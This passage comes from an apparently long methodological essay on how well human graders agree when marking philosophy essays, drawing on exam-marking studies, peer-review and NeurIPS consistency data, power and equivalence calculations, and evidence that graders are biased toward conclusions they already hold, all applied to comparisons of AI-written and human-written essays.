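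| | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between scripts | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Variance between markers | 0 | 0.8 |
| Leftover variance | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Reliability of one marker | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The reliability in the first region is 5.4 / (5.4 + 0 + 7.4), or 0.42, so about 58% of the variation in teachers' marks did not come from differences between scripts.

The teachers disagreed over which scripts were good, and hardly any of the disagreement came from some teachers being harsher than others. In the first region, two scripts averaged 9 and 13, but one teacher gave them 5 and 17, and another gave them 14 and 9. Adjusting each teacher's marks for severity would have left most of the disagreement in place.

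Each of these reliabilities is based on only three scripts, and Suchaut chose them to differ. In the real exam, one script in each region had earned 15 and the other two 11 and 9. By a count of Suchaut's table, 55 of the 66 teachers gave the best script a higher mark than either of the others. But they could barely tell the two average scripts apart. In the first region, the script that had earned 11 in the exam averaged 8.8, and the one that had earned 9 averaged 9.0.

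If the teachers had marked only the two average scripts, the same calculation would have given a reliability of zero in the first region and about 0.06 in the second, even though the teachers would have been just as skilled and given those scripts the same marks. A reliability figure therefore depends on the particular set of texts as much as on the graders.

### A hundred philosophy scripts in the 1930s

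The classic evidence on philosophy comes from an international inquiry into exams in the 1930s, backed by the Carnegie Foundation. As part of it, Henri Laugier and Dagmar Weinberg had five examiners mark 100 baccalauréat scripts in each of six subjects. They estimated that a stable average mark would require 13 examiners in mathematics and 127 in philosophy.

Those numbers depend on what counts as stable. According to Leclercq, Nicaise and Demeuse (2004), in *Docimologie critique*, Laugier and Weinberg wanted a reliability of 0.99, which means that the average marks of two separate panels of that size would correlate at 0.99. They used the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of the average of k graders from r, the reliability of one:

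reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Leclercq and colleagues list the numbers of examiners but not the correlations used to calculate them. Solving the formula for the correlation r gives their approximate values, with r = 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × k), where k is the number of examiners.

| Subject | Examiners needed | Implied reliability of one examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 127 | 0.44 |
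| French composition | 78 | 0.56 |
| English | 28 | 0.78 |
| Latin translation | 19 | 0.84 |
| Physics | 16 | 0.86 |
| Mathematics | 13 | 0.88 |

This assumes that Laugier and Weinberg started from the correlation between single examiners. Leclercq and colleagues give an example in which the starting figure is for a group of four. A similar reading with five examiners would raise the philosophy figure to about 0.80, but it would also raise the mathematics figure to 0.97, which is hard to believe. DSDEN 74's *Second ou avant dernier ?*, a local education authority's review of such experiments, reports that two examiners' marks for the same script differed by as much as 9 points out of 20 in mathematics and 12 in philosophy.

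The figure of 127 is high partly because 0.99 is an extreme standard. A reliability of 0.9 would satisfy most researchers and would require only 12 examiners in philosophy and two in mathematics. Laugier also had a reason to welcome an alarming figure. Martin (2002), in *Aux origines de la « science des examens » (1920-1940)*, describes how Laugier and the other founders of this "science of exams" campaigned to replace traditional exams with standardized tests. But the 0.99 standard can't explain why philosophy came last, since it applied to all six subjects.

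The implied reliability of 0.44 may overstate how closely the philosophy examiners agree, because it comes from correlations, which ignore differences in severity. Those differences also disadvantage candidates whose scripts go to harsh examiners.

Examiners also disagreed about which scripts should pass. Leclercq and colleagues report verdicts from six examiners per subject, one more than other accounts give, perhaps because they include the original exam mark. The six disagreed on 81% of the philosophy scripts, compared with 36% in mathematics. If they had each tossed a coin instead, they would have disagreed about 97% of the time. Disagreement in philosophy may have been high partly because the scripts were bunched near the pass mark, where a difference of one point can change the verdict. The six examiners unanimously failed 44% of the mathematics scripts but only 9% of the philosophy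 ones.

### Markers who disagree with themselves

Some of the disagreement between two graders arises because individual graders are inconsistent. Leclercq and colleagues describe an English experiment in which 14 historians re-marked 15 scripts after 12 to 19 months, with every trace of the first marking removed. The historians changed their verdict in 92 of the 210 cases.

DSDEN 74 reports that a professor of physiology re-marked 37 scripts for Laugier and Weinberg after three and a half years. He gave the same mark to only seven. His new marks agreed with his old ones about as well as they agreed with two colleagues' marks, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.59. The researchers then gave the scripts to a young woman who had passed her baccalauréat but knew nothing about the topic. Her marks correlated with the professors' at 0.51.

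This evidence covers only one novice and one set of scripts, and the account comes from a 1968 popular science magazine. But if she could agree with the experts almost as well as they agreed with each other, much of their agreement may have come from things anyone can see, such as clear sentences and good organization. Markers have tended to praise AI essays for these same qualities, so philosophers could agree closely about a set of AI essays without looking very hard at the arguments. A study could check this by adding a few educated non-philosophers to the panel and seeing whether they agree with the philosophers less than the philosophers agree with each other.

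### Marking philosophy and mathematics since then

A more recent example from philosophy is encouraging but tiny. Académie de Besançon's *Bilan atelier evaluation notation Mirbeau* (2023) describes a workshop where four philosophy teachers ranked four exam answers on whether knowledge harms sensibility. Three teachers gave the same ranking, and the fourth only swapped the top two answers. The average rank correlation between pairs of teachers is 0.9.

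That looks much better than 0.44, but all four teachers put the same two answers at the bottom, so these may have been much weaker than the others. Suchaut's teachers could spot an obvious difference too. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the marks were.

Even detailed marking schemes have not removed disagreement among French mathematics teachers. DSDEN 74 describes an experiment in which ten teachers marked 22 scripts, five using a scheme and five without one. The scheme narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest marks but did not close it. Another group spent more than 15 hours agreeing on a scheme with 120 points, and one script still got marks from 4 to 13 out of 20. Every marker could justify their mark, and the group could not decide who was right. When an answer was unclear, one teacher saw good reasoning in it and another saw a mistake, much as LMCA's experts did with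 vague critiques. Given these results in mathematics, a rubric probably won't make philosophers unanimous either.

### Referees and committees

Journal referees are more like the people who would grade AI philosophy than schoolteachers are. Studies of peer review have mostly left out philosophy, though Daily Nous has featured reviewer data from one philosophy journal. The large-scale evidence comes from other subjects.

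*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of agreement among referees, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34, so about a third of the variation in referees' ratings came from differences between the manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17 in studies that used categories such as "accept" and "reject".

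Even 0.34 may be too high. The larger studies found less agreement, possibly because small studies that found low agreement were never published. An average that gives more weight to the larger studies is 0.23. Bornmann and colleagues conclude that studies reporting high agreement are less credible than those reporting low agreement. They compared economics and law, the natural sciences, medicine and the social sciences, but had no separate category for the humanities.

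*What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* puts the reliability of a single grant reviewer at 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences and 0.19 in the sciences. Two other studies found much closer agreement among reviewers, but the figures of 0.21 and 0.19 show no sign of the huge gap that Laugier and Weinberg found between philosophy and mathematics. The kind of question may matter more than the subject, since a mathematics examiner checks whether an answer is right, while a grant reviewer in any subject has to guess whether a project is worth funding.

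The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice measured how consistent its decisions are. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the 2014 experiment, in which the organizers split the reviewers at random into two committees and sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 23.0% of the papers. Most of their agreement was about what to reject, because they accepted only 22.7% of submissions. Two committees that accepted the same share at random would have disagreed about 35% of the papers. Kappa is therefore about 0.35, and once again each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Some of these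 disagreements were close calls, and the rate falls to 16.0% if a borderline acceptance and a borderline rejection count as consistent.

A NeurIPS committee bases its decision on several reviews, so single reviewers would presumably agree even less than committees do. An average score for AI philosophy from a panel of three or four, even of experts, would be much less stable than it looks.

Choosing reviewers more carefully may not reduce disagreement much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews of applications to four Norwegian research funders. It examined the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, the research area and several other factors. Reviewers of the same gender disagreed less, but most of the effects were small.

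### Thirty-five counterarguments

In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026), Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues studied texts that more closely resemble philosophical critiques. Master's students in Sweden asked a language model to defend one of four claims, such as that humans are born with an innate capacity for language. Each student then wrote a counterargument of at least 300 words without AI help. An experienced teacher, also one of the researchers, scored 35 of the counterarguments from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including logic, style and correctness. Two fellow students and six AI models also scored each one.

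Adewumi and colleagues measured agreement with the teacher using Gwet's AC2, another coefficient that corrects for chance. They report perfect agreement (1) for the first set of student reviews, 0.83 for the second, 0.33 for five of the AI models and 0.17 for the sixth.

The students didn't always give the counterarguments the same scores as the teacher, although a perfect 1 should mean that they did. In an example from the paper, the teacher gave a text 5 for focus, logic, style and references, and the first student gave it 4 on each.

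The coefficients seem to describe average scores instead. If each set of scores is averaged over all 35 texts and rounded to a whole number, the first set of student scores matches the teacher's on all six qualities. The second set matches on five of the six (0.83), and five of the AI models match on two (0.33). Averages can match even when graders disagree about every text. If one grader gives two essays 5 and 3 and another gives them 3 and 5, both graders average 4 but disagree about which essay is better.

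Even the right calculation would need careful interpretation, because most of the scores were 4 or 5. A grader who gave every text a 4 would often match the teacher exactly without judging which counterarguments were better. ChatGPT 5.2 Instant may have come close to this. According to its own explanation, it scored content by counting words and gave several other qualities neutral baseline scores because judging them properly required a human reader.

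The study therefore doesn't show how closely the teacher and the students agreed about particular counterarguments. Adewumi and colleagues have made their data public, so someone could measure this, but the result would cover only one teacher and four topics, none of them mainly philosophical.

### Applying this to professional philosophers

Agreement on exam scripts probably overstates how well philosophers would agree about serious essays. Exam scripts range from hopeless to excellent, while essays by professors and the best AI systems are likely to be much closer in quality. Suppose the standard deviation in quality among such essays were half that of the scripts in Suchaut's first region, and graders were just as inconsistent. The variance between texts would fall to a quarter, from 5.4 to about 1.3, and the reliability of one grader would fall from 0.42 to 0.15.

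A team could raise its reliability coefficient by adding some terrible essays, which every grader would put at the bottom, but the graders would be no better at telling a good essay from a very good one. Many of the critiques that LMCA's experts scored were nearly worthless, which raised the experts' measured agreement somewhat in the same way.

Philosophers also have less in common than French examiners, who mark answers to a set question from a shared syllabus and have all been trained to expect a certain kind of essay. A specialist in formal epistemology and a specialist in Hegel may not even agree about what a good philosophy essay should try to do.

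Peer review, on the other hand, may understate how much expert graders would agree, because referees answer broader questions than a grading panel needs to. A list in *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They’re Reviewing* (Daily Nous, 2023) includes how cogent a paper's main arguments are, but also how important the topic is, whether the paper will be widely cited and whether anyone will still read it in a hundred years. Referees also consider whether a paper suits the journal. The Unjournal's evaluators agreed far less about how much a paper advanced knowledge than about its overall quality, so a panel that scored only the reasoning might well agree more than referees do. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality* calls rigor arguably the least subjective of the three, but notes that hardly anyone had tested how far reviewers agree about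 each one.

The same list includes a question about whether referees expect most other experts to share their verdict. Adding this question to a rubric would take graders a few seconds per essay. It would show whether philosophers can tell when their opinion is unusual, which the scores alone can't show.

Some philosophers think disagreement between referees does little harm. Aarhus University's *New article by Brad Wray* summarizes a 2025 paper in which Wray argues that critics of peer review overemphasize such disagreement. A journal editor can read two conflicting reports and decide which has the better reasons, and may have chosen the referees because they know about different things. This defense applies less to a team that grades AI philosophy by averaging scores, because an average leaves out the graders' reasons.

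A reliability between 0.2 and 0.5 seems a reasonable guess for a single philosopher grading serious essays. The grant reviewers are near the bottom of that range and the French philosophy examiners of the 1930s are near the top. Reliability might be higher for short critiques, at least if the graders have practiced with the same rubric. A team could measure its own graders' reliability by having them all score the same 20 or 30 essays before the main test, as long as those essays vary in quality about as much as the ones they will grade later.

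## How does disagreement among graders limit what they can detect?

A reliability of 0.34 is near the middle of the range that seems likely for one philosopher grading serious essays. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, estimated the same reliability for single reviewers of 2,076 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A grader this unreliable will often rank two essays in the wrong order. But a few hundred essays marked by such graders can reveal even a modest difference between human and AI writing.

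### From one score to a panel's average

The usual model of grading is very simple:

score = true score + error

The error covers everything that moves one grader's mark away from the average of all comparable graders, such as severity, a misreading or a bad mood.

Suppose a team collects philosophy essays by doctoral students and by an AI system and has graders mark them out of 100. Within each group, the true scores have a standard deviation of 5 marks and the errors have one of just under 7. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the variances are 25 and about 48.5. If the errors have nothing to do with the true scores, the two variances add up to the variance of the marks, and

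reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors) = 25 / (25 + 48.5) = 0.34

When several graders mark each essay, one grader's error partly cancels another's. Averaging k graders with independent errors divides the variance of the errors by k:

reliability of the average = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors / k)

This is another form of the Spearman-Brown formula. With three graders, the error variance falls to 16.2 and the reliability rises to 25 / (25 + 16.2), or 0.61. Each additional grader then adds less, so it would take 12 graders to reach 0.86 and 18 to reach 0.9.

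### The best score a perfect judge could get

Now suppose a perfect judge knows every essay's true score. The judge's scores still won't correlate perfectly with the panel's average, because the panel's average contains error. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the highest correlation the judge can expect:

ceiling = √(variance of true scores / variance of the panel's scores) = √reliability

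Epoch AI reports a model's result on LMCA as the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the average of the experts'. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest correlation a model could reach is about 0.85. Squaring 0.85 gives a reliability of about 0.72, so more than a quarter of the variation in the experts' overall scores is noise.

The square of the ceiling is also the expected correlation between two similar panels that score the same texts. Cumlin checked this on existing ratings by splitting the raters in half and treating each half as a separate panel. For 4,974 speech clips with eight ratings each, the predicted and actual correlations between the halves were both 0.80. The prediction was a little too low for another speech dataset (0.26, against an actual 0.30) but close for the other two datasets.

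LMCA's ceiling of 0.85 is uncertain. Cumlin recommends at least 50 texts with three ratings each for this kind of estimate, and LMCA's comes from about 50 critiques, many of which address the same positions. A model could also exceed the ceiling without judging arguments better. Cooper rated nearly all of the critiques, so a model that learned her personal leanings could predict part of what the formula counts as noise.

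It is a common mistake to treat the agreement between two experts as the ceiling. Two experts agree less well with each other than a perfect judge would agree with either of them, because both experts make errors. For any two judges whose errors are unrelated, the expected correlation is

correlation = √(reliability of the first judge × reliability of the second)

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses this formula for AI models whose own ratings are somewhat unstable. If two philosophers each have a reliability of 0.5, their scores should correlate at √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.5. A perfect judge has a reliability of 1 and should correlate with each philosopher at √(1 × 0.5), or 0.71. An AI grader that correlated with each of them at 0.6 would agree with them better than they agree with each other, but would still be well short of a perfect judge.

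The difference between a single rater and the ceiling can be very large when the panel is big. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the fluency of people speaking a second language. Two raters' scores correlated at 0.39 on average, and a single rater's scores correlated with the average of all 80 at 0.62. The ceiling was 0.99, since the errors of 80 people almost cancel out. A model whose scores correlated with that average at 0.8 would beat the typical rater but could still improve a lot.

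With a small panel, even an excellent grader can look poor. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) studied people's ratings of how safe a place looks in an image. The reliability of a single rating was only about 0.14, which puts the ceiling on correlation at 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. But the study's own model reached a correlation of only 0.26 where the ceiling was 0.74, so most of the shortfall probably came from the model rather than from noisy ratings.

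### How many essays a comparison needs

Suppose the AI system's essays really are worse than the students', by 2.5 marks on average. This is half the standard deviation of the true scores. Grading errors don't shrink the gap in marks, because they are as likely to raise an essay's mark as to lower it. However, they spread the marks out, which makes the gap harder to see. One grader's marks have a standard deviation of about 8.6, so a gap of 2.5 marks is only 0.29 standard deviations instead of 0.5. This shrinking is called attenuation, and it follows a simple rule when both gaps are in standard deviations:

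measured gap = true gap × √reliability

In this case, 0.5 × √0.34 is 0.29.

Researchers often plan a study to have 80% power, which is an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true gap is as big as they suppose. With the usual threshold of p < 0.05, the number of essays needed is roughly

essays per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (measured gap)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Even perfect graders would need about 63 human and 63 AI essays to detect a gap of half a standard deviation, because essay quality varies within each group. For graders who make errors, the number needed in each group is about 63 divided by their reliability.

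The table also gives the chance that a panel would correctly rank two randomly chosen essays from the same group, assuming that true scores and errors both follow a bell curve.

| Graders per essay | Reliability | Essays per group | Marks needed in total | Chance of ordering two essays correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 185 | 370 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 103 | 618 | 78% |
| 12 | 0.86 | 73 | 1,752 | 88% |
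| Unlimited | 1 | 63 | – | 100% |

If essays are easy to obtain, the cheapest plan is to collect more of them and have one grader mark each. Using three graders per essay reduces the number of essays needed by 44% but increases the amount of grading by two thirds. That could be worthwhile if professors write the human essays, because their time is expensive. AI essays cost almost nothing to produce, but even an unlimited number of them would only halve the number of human essays the team needs.

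These numbers hold only if the essays are independent, so 185 essays by 20 students would provide less information than 185 essays by 185 students. Each grader must also read both human and AI essays. Otherwise, a difference in how harshly the graders mark could look like a difference in quality between the human and AI essays.

Disagreement among graders makes verdicts on single essays much less reliable than verdicts on averages. One grader's mark for an essay has a margin of error of about 14 marks either way, so an essay marked 65 could easily have a true score of 55 or 75. The average mark of 185 essays has a margin of only about 1.2 marks. A panel may therefore have some confidence that an AI system writes slightly worse than doctoral students, but little idea whether a particular essay by the system is better than a particular student's.

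### What more essays cannot fix

The calculation so far treats errors as independent, but a grader may react to all AI prose in the same way. Suppose Ruth gives AI essays 3 marks more than the average philosopher would, and Omar gives them 2 marks fewer. Having them grade a thousand more essays would measure their tastes very precisely, but it wouldn't show what other philosophers think.

Suppose philosophers' tastes for AI prose vary with a standard deviation of 2.5 marks, half the standard deviation of the true scores. The average taste of a panel of twelve will then typically differ from the average taste of all philosophers by 2.5 / √12, or about 0.7 marks. A study has 80% power only if the gap is at least about 2.8 times this difference (the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 from before). Twelve graders therefore can't reliably detect an average gap smaller than about 2 marks, or 0.4 standard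 deviations of the true scores, however many essays they read. Detecting a gap half that size would take about four times as many graders.

Psychologists have the same problem when a sample of people respond to a sample of words or pictures. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that when everyone responds to the same words, adding people typically doesn't bring power close to 100%. Power levels off at a maximum that depends on the words and can be low. The same reasoning applies when a grading study adds essays but keeps the same graders.

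A team can avoid this limit by making a narrower claim. With enough essays, twelve graders can establish that they, on average, give the AI lower marks. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) draws this distinction for panels of AI models that rate language learners' writing. It reports higher reliability when only the panel's own judgment matters, and it advises researchers to state which claim they are making. For philosophy, the broader claim is usually more interesting, because few people want to know what twelve particular philosophers think of AI essays unless it indicates what others would think.

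Adding graders reduces the effect of differences in taste but not of a taste they share, such as a general suspicion of AI prose. The model doesn't treat a shared taste as error, because the true score is the average score from comparable graders, who have the same bias. Comparing the panel with a second one wouldn't reveal this bias either, because Cumlin's method assumes the two panels have similar biases, so they could agree closely and both be wrong.

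### When the essays are nearly as good as each other

Reliability falls when texts become more alike, as it did with the French exam scripts. In LMCA, true scores account for about 0.72 of the variance and errors for 0.28. If the standard deviation of the true scores halved, their variance would fall from 0.72 to 0.18, and the reliability would be 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or 0.39. The ceiling for a perfect judge would fall from 0.85 to 0.63.

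Something similar may happen as AI writing approaches professional level and the worst AI essays disappear. To detect a gap of half a standard deviation in true quality, a team would need about 87 essays per group if reliability were 0.72 and about 160 if it were 0.39.

When the essays differ less, half a standard deviation is also fewer marks. A gap of a fixed size, such as 2 marks, becomes a little easier to detect, because differences between individual essays hide it less. The smaller spread mainly makes it harder to rank the essays and to measure gaps that shrink along with the spread.

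The same thing happens with real ratings. In one of Cumlin's speech datasets, the ceiling was 0.95 for all clips but 0.82 for clean recordings alone, probably because those sound more alike.

Erosheva and colleagues describe an earlier study of grant review in which 43 reviewers scored 25 proposals that the NIH had already funded. The estimated reliability was zero. Other researchers cited this as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary, but funded proposals are nearly all good, so there was little difference in quality for the reviewers to detect.

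To show how much the range of quality affects reliability, Erosheva and colleagues recalculated the reliability of NIH proposal scores using only the best proposals. It was 0.34 across the full range, but the estimate fell to zero when they kept less than the top 69%. The reviewers and their scores were the same, so the drop isn't evidence of poor reviewing.

The drop to zero is somewhat misleading. Erosheva and colleagues chose the best proposals by their average scores, which squeezes those averages together and makes the agreement look worse. If they had picked the top 70% by true quality, and true quality followed a bell curve, the reliability would have been about 0.20. They also note that an estimate can be exactly zero by chance when each proposal has only two or three reviewers. A team that found zero reliability among excellent philosophy essays should therefore have the same graders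 score some weaker essays, to see whether they can tell the difference, before concluding that they were guessing.

### Comparing philosophy with other subjects

Attenuation can also make AI look better in subjects where experts disagree more. Suppose an AI system is one standard deviation worse than human experts in both philosophy and mathematics. The French examiners of the 1930s had implied reliabilities of about 0.44 in philosophy and 0.88 in mathematics. With graders like these, the system would appear to be √0.44, or about 0.66, standard deviations behind in philosophy and √0.88, or about 0.94, in mathematics. A reader might wrongly conclude that AI was closer to expert level in philosophy, when the gap looked smaller only because the philosophy graders disagreed more.

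The same mistake is possible within philosophy. If specialists in ethics disagree more than specialists in logic, an AI system that is equally weak in both will look better at ethics.

Dividing each measured gap by the square root of the reliability corrects this and gives one standard deviation in both subjects. But the correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimate, which is often poor. The correlation between the Unjournal's evaluators, for example, had a margin of error from 0.13 to 0.66. If a team measured a gap of 0.5 standard deviations and its reliability was that uncertain, the corrected gap could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.4, before allowing for uncertainty in the 0.5. The team should report the uncorrected gap as well.

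### The winner of a hundred essays

The essay with the highest score is usually less good than its score. An essay can come first by being very good or by having lucky errors, and the winner has usually had some of both. If scores and errors follow a bell curve, the best guess at an essay's true score is

expected true score = average + reliability × (score − average)

Suppose one grader marks each of 100 essays, and the average mark is 60. With the spread used earlier, the top mark will typically be about 81. By the formula, the essay with that mark has an expected true score of 60 + 0.34 × 21, or about 67. If three graders marked each essay and their marks were averaged, the top mark would typically be about 76, and the expected true score of the essay that received it would be about 70. The best of the 100 essays would typically have a true score of between 72 and 73, so the essay with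 the top mark is often not the best one, whether there is one grader or three.

Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, calculated how often this kind of selection goes wrong in grant review. The NIH proposals had an average of 2.79 reviewers each, with a single-reviewer reliability of 0.34. If the agency had funded the 18% with the best average scores, about 40% of the funded proposals would not have belonged in the true top 18%. For another funder, which chose as few as 5% of proposals using two reviewers each, the figure could have been as high as 75%. Most of the difference arose because the second funder selected a smaller share of proposals, which makes mistakes more common.

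These error rates are minimums, since Bartoš and Martinková assume that reviewers measure the right quality and make only random errors. But many of the mistakes are small, because a proposal that just misses the true top 18% is nearly as good as one that just gets in. Funders also often consider more than the average score.

The winners of the AI Philosophy Competition will probably be good essays, but a new panel would likely give them somewhat lower marks. This matters if someone compares the best AI essay with the average human one, or uses the winner's score to show what AI can do. The simplest remedy is to have graders who did not help choose the winner mark it again, mixed in with other essays, because their errors are unrelated to the luck that helped it win.

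### Showing that AI writes as well as people

A small study with unreliable graders will often find no statistically significant difference between human and AI essays even when the AI essays are clearly worse, so this result doesn't show that the two are equally good. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, mentions 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect". Almost all of them had drawn this conclusion just from a result that was not significant.

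Equivalence testing is the standard way to show that a gap between two groups is too small to matter, since no study can prove that the gap is exactly zero. Researchers decide in advance how large a gap would matter, say 2.5 marks in either direction. They then run two tests, one to see whether the data rule out the AI being at least 2.5 marks worse, and the other to see whether they rule out its being at least 2.5 marks better. If the data rule out both, the researchers can treat the two groups as equivalent for their purposes.

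In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain an easier way to get the same answer, which is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap and check whether all of it falls within the limits. Suppose two studies, each with one grader per essay and the spread of marks used earlier, both find the AI 1 mark behind.

| Essays per group | 90% confidence interval for the gap | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 2.5 marks? |
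|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | AI 3.8 marks behind to 1.8 ahead | No | Not shown |
| 200 | AI 2.4 marks behind to 0.4 ahead | No | Yes |

Both studies could report "no significant difference", but only the larger one supports a claim of parity. The smaller one hasn't settled the question.

The comparison of Oxford students with GPT-4 did not settle whether the AI essays were worse. They scored 3.1 marks lower, with a p-value of 0.10, which implies a 90% confidence interval from no gap to about 6 marks. The study supports a claim of parity only if a 6-mark gap is too small to matter.

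Showing parity means ruling out a gap of a given size, which takes slightly more essays than detecting a gap of that size. According to Lakens, a study with 80% power needs about 69 essays per group to rule out a gap of half a standard deviation, 191 for a gap of 0.3, and 1,713 for a gap of 0.1. These figures assume no true gap. They also use the standard deviation of the measured scores, so ruling out the same gap in true quality takes more essays when graders are unreliable. With a single-grader reliability of 0.34, ruling out a gap of half a standard deviation of true quality would take about 200 essays per group.

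The choice of limits matters a lot. When researchers have no theoretical or practical reason to choose particular limits, Lakens suggests setting them at the smallest difference the study has enough power to detect. With 100 essays per group, that would be about 0.4 standard deviations. But this approach gives smaller studies wider limits. With 20 essays per group, the limits would be about 0.9 standard deviations, so a study could report parity even if the AI system was much worse than its human competitors.

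Tomek and colleagues recommend asking what size of difference would matter in practice, and explaining the choice because other researchers may disagree. In philosophy, a team could have its panel grade essays by both professors and doctoral students, and use a fraction of the gap between the two groups' grades as its limit. A journal editor might prefer the smallest difference that would change a decision to publish.

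Setting the limits in marks is safer than setting them in standard deviations of the measured scores. In the example used here, half a standard deviation of one grader's marks is 4.3 marks, while half a standard deviation of the true scores is 2.5. Graders who disagreed more would spread the marks out more and widen the limits further, so a team could make a large gap count as parity just by recruiting such graders.

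Differences in taste also limit claims of parity. With the twelve graders described earlier, the 90% confidence interval for philosophers in general would extend about 1.2 marks either side of the measured gap, however many essays they read, so they could not show parity to within 1 mark. If philosophers also tend to take 2 marks off prose that sounds like AI, equal marks would mean that the AI had written the better essays.

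## Can a rubric separate rigor from agreement with the grader's views?

Graders may share a preference for certain conclusions, as well as a dislike of AI prose. A well-argued essay for the other side would then get low marks however large the panel. The usual safeguard is a rubric based on the quality of the reasoning. But experiments with scientists, and a small one with philosophers and theologians, suggest that people find it hard to judge an argument's quality separately from whether they agree with its conclusion.

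### How divided philosophers are

In 2009, the website PhilPapers surveyed 3,226 people about their philosophical views, including 1,803 philosophy faculty or PhDs and 829 graduate students. Econlib (2009) lists results for the whole group. 53% accepted or leaned toward moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and 31% toward anti-realism. 54% favored physicalism, the view that everything mental is physical, and 29% rejected it. 51% thought free will is compatible with determinism, 18% thought we have a kind of free will that determinism would rule out, and 15% thought we have none.

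If a team picked three graders at random from these respondents, the chance that none of them leaned toward moral anti-realism would be about one in three (0.69³ = 0.33). Three such graders might agree closely that an anti-realist essay was poor, partly because they all rejected its conclusion.

### What prior beliefs do to a score

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested whether referees judge a study's methods by its results. He sent a short manuscript to 75 reviewers for a journal of behaviorist psychology and received 67 reviews. The manuscript described a fictitious experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it later, an effect that behaviorists had strongly denied. Every reviewer read the same introduction and methods. One group saw results that favored the behaviorists, another saw the data swapped so that the results went against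 them, and a third saw no results.

| | Congenial results | Uncongenial results | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodology (0 to 6) | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Recommendation (0 to 6) | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Noticed an accidental error | 25% | 71% | 36% |

The error was a typing mistake that had eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Reviewers who disliked the results were much more likely to notice it. This is a problem for any rubric that counts mistakes, because a grader may list only real mistakes and still have searched harder in essays they disagreed with. Similarly, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker.

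Mahoney's form had a separate line for methodology, but the results still influenced the methodology score. Among reviewers who saw clear results, methodology ratings and final recommendations had a correlation of 0.94, so they were hardly separate judgments. Adewumi and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.919, between scores for logic and correctness. This is weaker evidence because they compared graders' averages, and a generous grader will tend to score both highly.

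Mahoney's study had only about 13 reviewers per group, and the methodology ratings did not differ significantly across all five groups, two of which saw ambiguous results. He also inferred the reviewers' views from the journal they worked for. Koehler's 1993 experiment used people with more definite allegiances. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Koehler sent descriptions of a telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied. He varied both the quality of the experiment and whether it found evidence of telepathy. Each side gave better ratings to experiments that supported its own view. This effect was slightly larger among the skeptics, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

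EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarizes a larger trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopedics journals each read one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers gave the positive version higher scores for its methods and found fewer errors in it. They probably had no theory to defend and just preferred a positive result, so even graders with little stake in a conclusion may let it affect their scores for rigor.

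An argument's conclusion can sometimes be a good reason to doubt the argument. If a tidy proof concludes that 1 = 2, a reader should suspect a hidden mistake even before finding one, and a physicalist could treat a clever argument for the soul the same way. But until the physicalist finds a mistake, their only reason to doubt the argument is its conclusion, so a low mark for rigor would reflect only their physicalism.

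### One argument, two conclusions

Tobia, in *Does Religious Belief Impact Philosophical Analysis?*, ran a similar experiment on 64 people with a background in philosophy or theology, recruited through a blog on the philosophy of religion. They all read two short arguments. The first was a version of Alvin Plantinga's argument for God:

1. Whatever is possibly necessary is necessary.
2. A being is maximally great if, necessarily, it exists and is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good.
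3. It is possible that there is a maximally great being.
4. Therefore, there is one.

In the second argument, the third line was instead that it is possible that *no* such being exists, and the conclusion was that none does.

Participants said whether each argument was valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises, and rated its strength from 1 to 10. Of the theists, 88% called the argument for God valid, and 65% called the argument against God valid. On average, theists rated the argument for God 2.43 points stronger than the argument against, agnostics rated it 0.43 points stronger, and atheists rated it 1.20 points weaker.

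The strength ratings are hard to interpret. Given the first two lines, the two versions of the third line can't both be true, so anyone who believes in a maximally great being has to reject one of them. A theist who rates the argument for God as stronger may just be reporting which premise they believe. The validity ratings are better evidence of bias, because validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are true.

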